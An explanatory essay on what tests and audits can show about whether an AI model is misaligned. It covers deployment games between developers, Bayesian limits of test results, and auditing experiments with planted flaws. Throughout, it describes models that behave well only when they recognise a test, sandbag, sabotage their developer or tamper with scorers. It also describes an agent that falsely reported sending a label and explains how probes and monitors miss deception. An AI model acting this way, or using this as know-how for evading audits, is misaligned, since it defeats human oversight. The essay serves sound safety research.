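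These results depend most on the assumption that the two systems share their flaws. Suppose instead that each is misaligned independently with probability p, and that one misaligned deployment is still enough for disaster. A developer that holds back then removes a separate source of danger, even if its rival deploys. If p is above 1/11 (about 9.1%), both hold back whatever they expect of each other, so neither needs assurance. Between 1/21 (about 4.8%) and 1/11, each wants to deploy only if the other does not, which is a game of chicken. The prisoner's dilemma moves down to the range between 2.4% and 4.8%. Real developers probably fall between the shared and independent cases, since they use similar but not identical training methods. The more alike their systems are, the less a developer reduces the risk by holding back alone.

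Both versions optimistically assume that the developers have the same estimate of p. In the version with shared flaws, if A thinks the risk is 3% and B thinks it is 30%, A deploys regardless of what B does. B knows this and believes that holding back would not prevent a disaster, so it deploys too, despite thinking there is a 30% chance of one.

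## What a passed or failed test can prove

A test result should change a developer's estimate that its system is misaligned, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The rule combines the estimate before the test (the prior) with the detection rate and the false alarm rate. If M means that the system is misaligned, then after a flag

P(M | flag) = P(M) × detection rate ÷ [P(M) × detection rate + (1 − P(M)) × false alarm rate]

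After a pass, the formula is the same except that 100% minus each rate replaces the rate itself.

Suppose the prior probability of misalignment is 20%, and the test flags 70% of misaligned systems and 5% of aligned ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 are misaligned, and the test flags 140 of them. It also flags 40 of the 800 aligned systems. So 140 of the 180 flagged systems (78%) are misaligned, as are 60 of the 820 systems that pass (7.3%).

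In the two-developer model with a shared flaw, both developers gain by deploying together only when the risk is below 1/21 (4.8%), and they can settle on holding back only when it is above 1/11 (9.1%). If both see the flag, each will hold back even if it is only 2% confident that the other will. If both see the pass, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both deploy and each loses 0.27 on average. A pass would justify joint deployment only if the detection rate were above 81%.

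| Detection rate (false alarm rate 5%) | Risk after a flag | Risk after a pass | Situation after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 15.6% | assurance game |
| 70% | 78% | 7.3% | prisoner's dilemma |
| 90% | 82% | 2.6% | both gain by deploying |

These rates are invented, though researchers have measured real ones on models with planted misalignment. A moderately good test can do harm. Two developers who trusted each other enough to hold back at 20% would each get 0 without a test. With the 70% test, they deploy after every pass and lose 0.22 on average. The 30% test doesn't change their decision, because a pass only raises the confidence each needs in the other to hold back from 25% to 37%. But if both developers would have deployed without a test, the 70% test reduces their average loss from 1.60 to 0.22, provided they hold back after a flag.

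The prior matters as much as the test. A developer who started at 1% instead of 20% should put the risk at only 12% after the same flag from the 70% test, so two developers can honestly disagree about what one result means. *The First Positive* (2000) describes an extreme medical case, in which a test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000 had produced no false alarms in 13,000 cases. A positive result is conclusive if the test never produces false alarms, but if its true false alarm rate is 1 in 13,000, a positive result means only a 4.9% chance of having the condition.

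### Zero failures in many runs

A developer has a similar problem when it runs a system many times and sees no failures. If the system fails with probability r on each run, independently, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − r)^n. This chance drops to 5% when r is about 3/n, so statisticians use the "rule of three", which takes 3/n as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for r. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. After 300 operations without a disaster, the risk could still be as high as 1% per operation.

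*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) lists nine combinations of a language model and a question template that produced no failures in 100,000 evaluations. By the rule of three, their failure rates could still be as high as 0.003%. Showing the 99.999% reliability in the title would take 300,000 evaluations without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that tests can miss failures simply because developers test systems far less than customers use them, even when the test questions are typical of real use. A system with a failure rate of 0.003% would fail about 3,000 times in 100 million uses.

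There is no single neutral way to turn a clean record into a forecast. Suppose a system has passed 1,000 tests and will do the same kind of work 1,000 more times. If all failure rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure is about 50%. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, it is about 29%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends using whatever real information one has, and warns that using the upper limit of the failure rate to be conservative can backfire. In its medical example, the upper limit for the false alarm rate is 3 in 13,000. At that rate, a positive result would mean only a 1.7% chance of having the condition, so a doctor who relied on the upper limit might dismiss a true case.

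A count of zero failures also depends on how well graders look for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial searched for harm before drawing conclusions from the absence of harm. If graders notice only half of a system's failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a procedure that uses about 700,000 samples. It assumes that there are at most ten new types of failure and that its search will find any type that appears at least ten times. If the search finds none, we can conclude with 95% confidence that no new type occurs more than about once in 35,000 samples. The rule of three would give a limit of about one in 233,000, but only for a single type of failure that reviewers would recognise the first time they saw it.

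### Systems that behave differently when tested

All these limits assume that the system behaves in tests as it will in use. Suppose a misaligned system recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them. Only a tenth of the clean runs then count as evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper limit after 100,000 runs rises from 0.003% to 0.03%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs can set a limit. Auditors have begun to measure how often frontier models recognise tests.

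Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes two ways an AI system could pass a test and still be unsafe. The system may already be misbehaving in ways that its testers fail to catch. Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, until an investigation found that he had used performance-enhancing drugs throughout his career. The system could also behave well only as long as people have power over it, like King Lear's daughters, who flattered him while he was deciding who would inherit his kingdom and showed their contempt once they had it. Better lie detection during tests would not necessarily reveal what such a system would do once people lost that power.

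Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability, which asks whether the available observations could ever single out one explanation. The argument has three assumptions:

- Testers observe the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The system can act on cues that are correlated with being tested.
- There are two possible systems, one aligned and one not, that behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

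If an aligned system and a misaligned one behave the same way under test, both are equally likely to produce any given test record, so no rule that uses only those records can tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, a pass leaves their relative odds unchanged because both were equally likely to pass. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

Santos-Grueiro simulated agents crossing a grid with deadly lava tiles. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always marked the bridge. In deployment, they appeared only half the time. One agent avoided lava everywhere, while another took a risky shortcut whenever guardrails were sparse. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%. Eight failures in 100,000 runs would normally support an upper limit of about 0.014% on the second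 agent's failure rate, but its rate in deployment was more than 3,000 times that.

The theorem is not surprising, since the third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. It shows that a pass is compatible with hidden misalignment, but not how likely hidden misalignment is. A model can easily learn to respond differently in evaluation and deployment when somebody trains it to. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. After about 1,500 examples, the model chose the right label every time on new questions. The experiment does not show whether a model would learn this in ordinary training, which might favour systems that behave the same way everywhere because they are simpler.

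The switch was also crude. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 16% of 2,880 cases and produced no valid label at all in two-thirds. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that good behaviour under a standard test may not extend to similar situations. The result is also somewhat encouraging, because testers who varied their wording would have noticed something was wrong, though a more capable model might not fail this way.

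If even a minority of misaligned systems recognise every test, testing can't reduce the risk below a certain level. Suppose the prior is again 20%, and a quarter of misaligned systems recognise every test. A series of otherwise perfect tests would screen out all the other misaligned systems, but the risk among those that pass would still be 5.9%, which is above 1/21. A pass would justify joint deployment only if fewer than one in five misaligned systems could recognise every test.

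One remedy is to give the system fewer cues about whether it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and deployment, based on how much information the cues carry. Telling the two apart with certainty requires one bit. If the cues carry only 0.007 bits, the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. That limit would be reassuring if the action were a rude reply, but not if it were an attempt to disable oversight. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 points would require cues that carry 10,000 times less information.

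Another remedy is to look inside the system. Two systems that give the same answers may compute them differently, and interpretability tools might reveal the difference. This gets around the theorem because testers can observe more than behaviour. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools can provide a guarantee.

### Limits on mathematical proof

A mathematical proof could in principle cover situations that nobody has tested. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* collects results on why such proofs are hard to get. The most general, Rice's theorem, implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

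*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2024) explains why this applies to alignment. Suppose a program V could correctly classify any AI system as aligned or misaligned. Someone could then build a system that runs a copy of V on its own code, misbehaves if the result is "aligned", and behaves well if the result is "misaligned". V is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

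Agarwal (2026) acknowledges in *No Certificate for Alignment* that the theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed input lengths and finite precision. In principle, someone could test every input, but an input of just 300 bits, about 38 characters of plain text, has roughly 10^90 possible values, far too many to test. Cleverer methods are also limited. For a common type of neural network, checking even simple properties is NP-complete, which means that no known method can settle every case in a reasonable time as the networks get larger.

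Agarwal argues that a second barrier would remain even with a fast method. A practical test contains finitely many questions, and a misaligned system may differ from an aligned one only on questions the test leaves out. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is 0.05 or less. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on numbers between those values, so a tester who never tries a number in that range cannot tell them apart.

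Agarwal concludes that a verifier can have any two of three properties, but not all three: being sound (never clearing a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and fast. In one experiment, a sound and fast method could certify only about half of the region in which a tiny network with 32 hidden units was supposed to behave safely, and it gave no verdict on larger regions. The network was only about 95% accurate, so real errors may explain part of the shortfall.

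These worst-case results rule out a method that works for every system, but a developer only needs one that works for its own, and knowing how that system is built can make the problem much easier. No program can decide for all programs whether they eventually stop, but a program that prints one word and exits clearly will. In Agarwal's example, a tester who asked 100 random questions would have an 87% chance of including one between 0.04 and 0.06, while a tester who knew that the system had a single threshold could tell the two systems apart with one question at 0.05.

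Melo and colleagues propose building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. For example, a filter could check every output and replace any unacceptable one with a safe default. The system would then provably never produce an output that the filter rejects. But someone still has to write a filter that recognises everything unacceptable, which is most of the problem for open-ended work.

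*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes much further and presents five lines of proof, each supposedly enough to show that alignment is impossible, even if a small margin of error is allowed. This does not follow from verification being hard in the worst case, because a system can be aligned even if nobody can prove it, and a particular system may be easier to verify than the worst case. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concedes that someone might verify one fixed system at one moment. The paper's more relevant result is that no algorithm can decide in general whether a guarantee will still hold after the system next modifies itself. Developers who keep updating a model would have a related problem, since a proof about one version need not cover the next.

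Today's large language models lack the simple structure that makes verification easy. The formal results do not rule out verifying any particular model, but we should not expect a general-purpose alignment checker to verify every model.

### Choosing models with a detector or training against it

How developers use a test also affects what its result means. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), the researcher Matt MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models using randomly chosen ideas, discarding each model that fails until one passes, Bayes' rule gives a 50% chance that the passing model is aligned.

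Suppose the developer makes passing the test one of the goals of training. MacDermott assumes that a small change to a misaligned model's weights would let it pass. Training will then probably find that change, and the chance that the resulting model is aligned stays at about 10%. In MacDermott's analogy, Alice wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker, so she asks strangers to translate a sentence. Bob puts up a poster that announces the test and the prize, and the first person to read it looks up the answer. A correct translation is much stronger evidence that someone speaks French in Alice's case than in Bob's.

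A developer who detects misalignment can discard the model and try another method. MacDermott wrote the post to answer the view that the developer can only pause, which is implausible, or train against the detector, which is futile. Discarding a model requires each developer to hold back one model but doesn't require a whole industry to stop. It can be expensive, though, since the developer in the example would have to train between five and six models on average before one passed.

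It also works badly if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. Further retraining doesn't improve on this, because the next model to pass also has a 2% chance. MacDermott notes that several independent detectors could replace a single good one. With seven such detectors, passing all seven would raise the chance from 1% to 56%. But if one trick fools all seven, they provide little more evidence than one.

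One reader objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of the ideas work and a 50% chance that a fifth of them do. On average, 10% of ideas still work, but if the developer retrains until a model passes, the chance that the passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 35%. If no idea works, the developer still eventually gets a pass, but the model that passes is misaligned. A long run of failures should therefore make the developer more suspicious of the model that finally passes.

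Others think MacDermott draws the line too sharply. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that ordinary training goals already include many imperfect signs of alignment, and that developers should train on some and keep others in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which discusses tools that read a model's written reasoning, also argues that training on signs of good behaviour can help produce it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* predicts that researchers could use a detector to find ways of preventing misalignment, especially if the detector is hard to fool.

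This partly depends on MacDermott's assumption that the test is easy to get around. If training makes a model honest more easily than it hides the model's dishonesty, training against the detector may help. But the developer can no longer rely on the detection rate it measured before training, because training has selected for models that pass. To find out whether the model improved, the developer needs a test it kept out of training.

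### One bad act and many good ones

Bayes' rule also shows that a failed test can be much stronger evidence of misalignment than a passed test is of alignment. Suppose misaligned systems try to copy themselves to an outside server in 1% of tests, and aligned systems do so in 1 test out of 100,000. If the estimated probability that a system is misaligned starts at 20%, one attempt raises it to 99.6%, while one test without an attempt lowers it only to 19.8%.

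Gumbau Mezquita defines an aligned system as one that behaves acceptably on every input, so one violation refutes alignment. Under Carlsmith's narrower notion of practical alignment, the violation has to occur on an input the system will actually receive. The violation also has to be unambiguous because, as *Misalignment classifiers* points out, a wrong answer may be either a deception or a mistake. The paper finds better evidence in cases from the evaluation group METR, in which agents tampered with the program that scored their work instead of improving the work, and could later report that this was against the instructions.

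Harm alone does not prove misalignment, since it may be accidental. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* adds that people can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" if they decide afterwards what they intended, and recommends setting the standard in advance. Redwood Research also warns that enough pressure from testers might make any model look misaligned, so auditors who want to convince others have to show that they used only modest pressure.

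Proving alignment is harder because it requires evidence about what a system will not do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary AI research, which mainly demonstrates what systems can do. The paper borrows the idea of a severe test from the philosophy of science. Good behaviour supports a claim of safety only if the test would probably have exposed a dangerous system. By Bayes' rule, a pass is informative only when the detection rate is high, so a thousand polite answers to ordinary questions are very weak evidence. A system that does not recognise the test and passes up a realistic chance to disable its monitoring provides better evidence, but this mainly supports predictions about similar opportunities.

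## Experiments in which auditors search for planted misalignment

Nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned models to practise on, so researchers measure detection rates on models with planted misalignment. In an auditing game, a red team plants a flaw in a model, and a blue team tries to find it without being told what it is. If some of the models have no flaw, researchers can also measure false alarms.

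The blue team's chances may depend on its access. Auditors with black-box access can only send the model text and read its replies, while those with white-box access can also read or alter the activity inside it. Some games let auditors search the training data or train the model further.

### What inside access adds

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not want, and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams investigating the model found the objective. Human teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so it could provide evidence from only four human attempts.

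Researchers can run an AI auditor many times, starting afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that played the same auditing game with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time, and often lost because it fixed on an early idea and stopped looking. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers also used the game to develop it.

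Anthropic built two other agents. One held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and turned up 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to pick them out from many suspicious transcripts. The other wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described to it, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The three agents were tested on different flaws, so the comparison is rough, but it seems much easier to confirm a suspected flaw than to find one nobody has thought of.

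Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of flaws by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which produced 56 models. An investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

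With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool, in which a second AI model writes many varied openings for the target model to continue. White-box tools helped only on some models. On those that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost 4 points. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 points.

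The agent struggled partly because it couldn't use what the tools gave it. One planted behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. An interpretability tool picked out internal features related to competitive programming, a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The same tool did help with a model biased against AI regulation, raising success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though two black-box tools reached 15 in 16.

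This result suggests that reading a model's internals adds less than one might hope, at least for an investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of the same tools. The result does not contradict Anthropic's earlier finding about training data, because none of the 13 tool sets included a search of that data.

The scoring is also generous, since a run can succeed even if most of its ten guesses are wrong. Every one of the 56 models has a flaw, so the benchmark doesn't measure the false alarm rate. A developer deciding whether to shelve a model would need to know whether it has a flaw at all and, if so, which guess to believe.

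### When some of the models are innocent

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blue team of auditors did badly at telling sandbagging models from benign ones. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. The red team, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained two models to sandbag unless the prompt contained a password, while three other models were benign. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

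In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | True state | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
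| Oak | sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin would have averaged two and a half in each. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its credences, since the rules required at least 90% on a sandbagger to win, but it still clearly leaned the wrong way on most models.

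Most of the blue team's errors came from black-box methods. Cedar imitated a weaker model so well that its mistakes looked genuine, while the benign models' habits looked like sabotage. Yew was a copy of a weak model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team could compare it with the original, which they knew was benign, but they expected Yew to be more capable and so mistook ordinary incompetence for pretence.

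White-box evidence was better. Measurements of internal activity pointed to deception in Cedar across many tasks, but they also responded to harmless double negatives, and the blue team was not confident enough to rely on them. Training access helped most. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, which exposed it. The same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time to try it. The method also raised the score of Baobab, a benign model, by 10 points on a set of science questions, so Baobab stayed under suspicion.

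Training on one correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, so this particular flaw is easier to fix than to detect. A developer could apply the training to every model without working out which ones were sandbagging. But the method requires a correct answer to train on, which testers may not have for a model with unwanted aims. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

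In an easier trial game, where the benign models had no odd behaviors, the blue team raised no false alarms and clearly caught one of the two sandbagging models. The number of false alarms therefore depends a lot on how oddly the benign models behave, and real models can behave oddly even when they are benign.

Auditors do much better when the misaligned models don't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. Anthropic's automated auditor generated about 2,100 test transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the evidence. He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to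 harm the company above 97% and wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment".

Without him, the automated auditor would have exposed only one of the three. It had found clear evidence against the other two, including reasoning in which a model described its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. But its overall report left this evidence out, and the evidence didn't stand out in its average scores, which covered thousands of transcripts in which even the benign models sometimes misbehaved.

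Five models are too few to establish how often auditors miss saboteurs or wrongly flag benign models. At 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing both benign models is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

### Probes that read a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that scores a model's internal activity for something like dishonesty. Researchers train it on examples labelled honest or dishonest. It takes little compute to run, and in principle it could catch a lie that nobody could spot from the text.

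In 2024, researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears, and follow-up work found that probes could detect them. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that detected at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated that work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. With this corrected, the detection rate was 73.2%.

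Probes have often failed on kinds of lie they were not trained on. Researchers commonly score a probe by how often it rates a random dishonest example as more likely to be dishonest than a random honest one, so a perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports scores above 0.95 for probes tested on the kind of statement they were trained on. The same probes missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another unusual kind of lie scored about 0.28 on more ordinary statements, which means it tended to rate the honest ones as more likely to be dishonest.

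One reason may be that probes learn surface features of their training examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used a language model to pick out the components of internal activity that seemed to reflect deception in general, and trained probes on only those. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test material itself for reports about insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. Labels may be another reason. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some "deception" probes are trained on data that teaches them to detect lies, which are not the same as deception.

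Probes trained on models that lie under instruction face a harder test on models that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues made 13 models of the second kind. One treated its user as a woman, using feminine word endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that did not read the models' written reasoning scored 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on lies learned in training.

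Four months later, a larger effort succeeded in the same setting. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected about 163,000 labelled transcripts and built a probe that combines information from many words and several layers of the model. They compared two models that give the same denial of the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only one is lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies with a 3% false alarm rate. Santos-Grueiro's theorem rules out telling such a pair apart by behaviour alone, but the probe separated them using information from inside the models.

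Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on agents that carried out a hidden side task while working for a user. The best probe scored 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. However, the researchers had instructed the agents to do the side task. The probes worked by asking the agent a follow-up question. On one set of long tasks, a general question about misaligned actions caused too many false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. An auditor of an unfamiliar model may not know what to ask.

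### Do the test cases contain real deception?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that good scores on such examples are much evidence of how a detector would perform in the most dangerous cases. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers don't have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception to show that a detector works on it.

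Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning anything. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea what its owner believes. A sleeper agent may also just be responding to its trigger. To distinguish reflex from deliberate deception, researchers would have to vary what the audience seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

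In other examples, the model may be writing fiction rather than lying. One widely used honesty test tells the model that it is a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture, as a novelist would, and then assured the President that every document was safe. The test counts this as dishonest, but an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it insisted on this so firmly that they think it was sincerely mistaken.

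A detector could therefore score well by recognising role-play or reflexes and still miss a system that deceives as part of a plan. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show that detectors work on strategic deception, though they don't claim that detectors will fail. A developer would want evidence that a detector works before doing something as costly as pausing a release.

Cooney and colleagues accept much of this. They surveyed seven families of existing models with planted flaws and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore verified the belief first, by checking that the model states it in its written reasoning and acts on it in new tasks, as with the French translations. Smith and colleagues had considered using written reasoning this way but objected that it counts any deception the model doesn't write down as honesty.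 This problem affected the results, because an AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, the best of the four detectors, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their deception.

*Telling FIBS* responds by leaving intent out and looking for statements that the model believes are false. This catches a strategic deceiver that lies outright, but not one that misleads people with true statements. Researchers still have to establish what the model believes. In the hidden-goal experiment, they inferred this from the model's training, but Smith and colleagues warn that training sometimes fails to implant the intended belief.

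Researchers can compare what an agent says with what it did, which doesn't require knowing what it believes. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put agents under pressure during everyday computer tasks and checked their reports against the logs. One agent could not forward a return label because the file was unreadable. It created a text file with the original filename, emailed that instead, and told the user it had sent the printable label. Nobody had asked it to lie, and researchers can establish what happened from the log whether or not the agent had a plan.

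Probes did worse on this material. A probe for false claims caught 56.8% of them with a 2% false alarm rate, but only 18.9% when the researchers held false alarms to 1%. At the 2% rate, an auditor checking a million honest transcripts would get 20,000 false alarms. The test was imperfect because the researchers replayed the transcripts through a different model and probed that model's activity instead of the agent's.

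How much the objection matters depends on what a developer wants to conclude. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector that responds only to something correlated with lying can still help a developer decide where to look for misalignment. To verify alignment, the developer would need a detector that comes much closer to fulfilling the strong hope.

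### What planted flaws leave out

A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas an unplanned flaw might be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason in writing about underperforming, where a monitor might have noticed. They think a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be easier to detect, or might adapt when auditors try to draw out its abilities.

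A more basic limit is that researchers must confirm a flaw exists before they can score anyone on finding it. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so a red team can use only models whose lies show up in at least some setting. The published detection rates therefore exclude flaws that no known method can reveal, and the rate for all flaws could be lower.

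The experiments also don't show developers how likely a real model is to be misaligned, since the red team decides that two models in five, or all 56, will have a flaw. The red team also has to think of each flaw before planting it. Marks (2025) argued in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that auditing should become a field that progresses by improving measurable scores. The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed in the comments, arguing that great science comes from new concepts that can't be compared numerically with the old ones. Better scores on familiar flaws may not help much if the dangerous ones are of a kind nobody has described yet. But benchmarks have already shown that some tools don't work, and auditors can use that knowledge now.

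### Is detection tractable?

Bowman gave an optimistic assessment in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), before most of these results were available. He compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling, in which bumpers keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutters. Developers would audit a model repeatedly during training and keep monitoring it after release. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage and try again. The plan relies on his claim that detecting misalignment "seems tractable", meaning that if an early human-level system were misaligned enough to do irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time.

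He cites the success of the original auditing game but acknowledges that its conditions were fairly favourable. He also says that there have been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is some evidence that today's flaws tend to be detectable, but nobody would have counted a flaw that got past every test.

Bowman doesn't expect any single method to be reliable enough, but he expects about half a dozen together to be sufficient. As with MacDermott's seven detectors, whether they are depends on how much the methods fail on the same models. *AuditBench* gives mixed evidence. One automated testing tool did slightly worse than ordinary chat overall but much better at finding models that defer to users even when the users are wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17 for ordinary chat), so the two methods complement each other. On the hardest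 models, though, adding any one of the tools to ordinary chat made almost no difference.

Bowman expects his claim to start failing once systems are well above human level at reasoning about AI safety. It also depends on models not being able to do much more reasoning without writing it down than they could in early 2025, and Hollinsworth and colleagues cite evidence that this ability is growing. Their probes, which don't need the written reasoning, may partly make up for this.

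Even if auditors clearly succeeded at finding warning signs, developers would still need judgement to interpret and act on them. Bowman admits that tests of behaviour don't sharply separate mistakes from deliberate misconduct. He adds that it is prudent for a developer to investigate more risks, and more deeply, if it has reasonable assurance that others aren't already taking much greater risks. A developer's response to an ambiguous result would therefore depend on its rivals, as in the two-developer model.

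The experiments fit his claim best if it means only that a suitable technique exists. Training on one correct answer would have exposed Oak, but the blue team didn't get round to it. The automated auditor had transcripts in which saboteurs stated their goal, but left them out of its summary. A developer that relied on the blue team's final verdict on Oak, or on the automated summary alone, could still have released a misaligned model.

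## Audits of frontier models whose alignment is unknown

Treutlein and colleagues knew which of their five Claude models they had trained to commit sabotage, so they could check Bowman's verdicts. Auditors of a new frontier model can't check their verdicts this way, because they don't know in advance whether it is misaligned. A rival developer knows even less, because it sees only what the auditors and the model's maker publish.

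### A thirtyfold improvement with two explanations

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of training meant to stop models from scheming. They measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). One rule bans covert actions and strategic deception. Another requires the model to refuse a task and raise the matter openly if it cannot comply.

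The researchers tested the trained models in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built to differ from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

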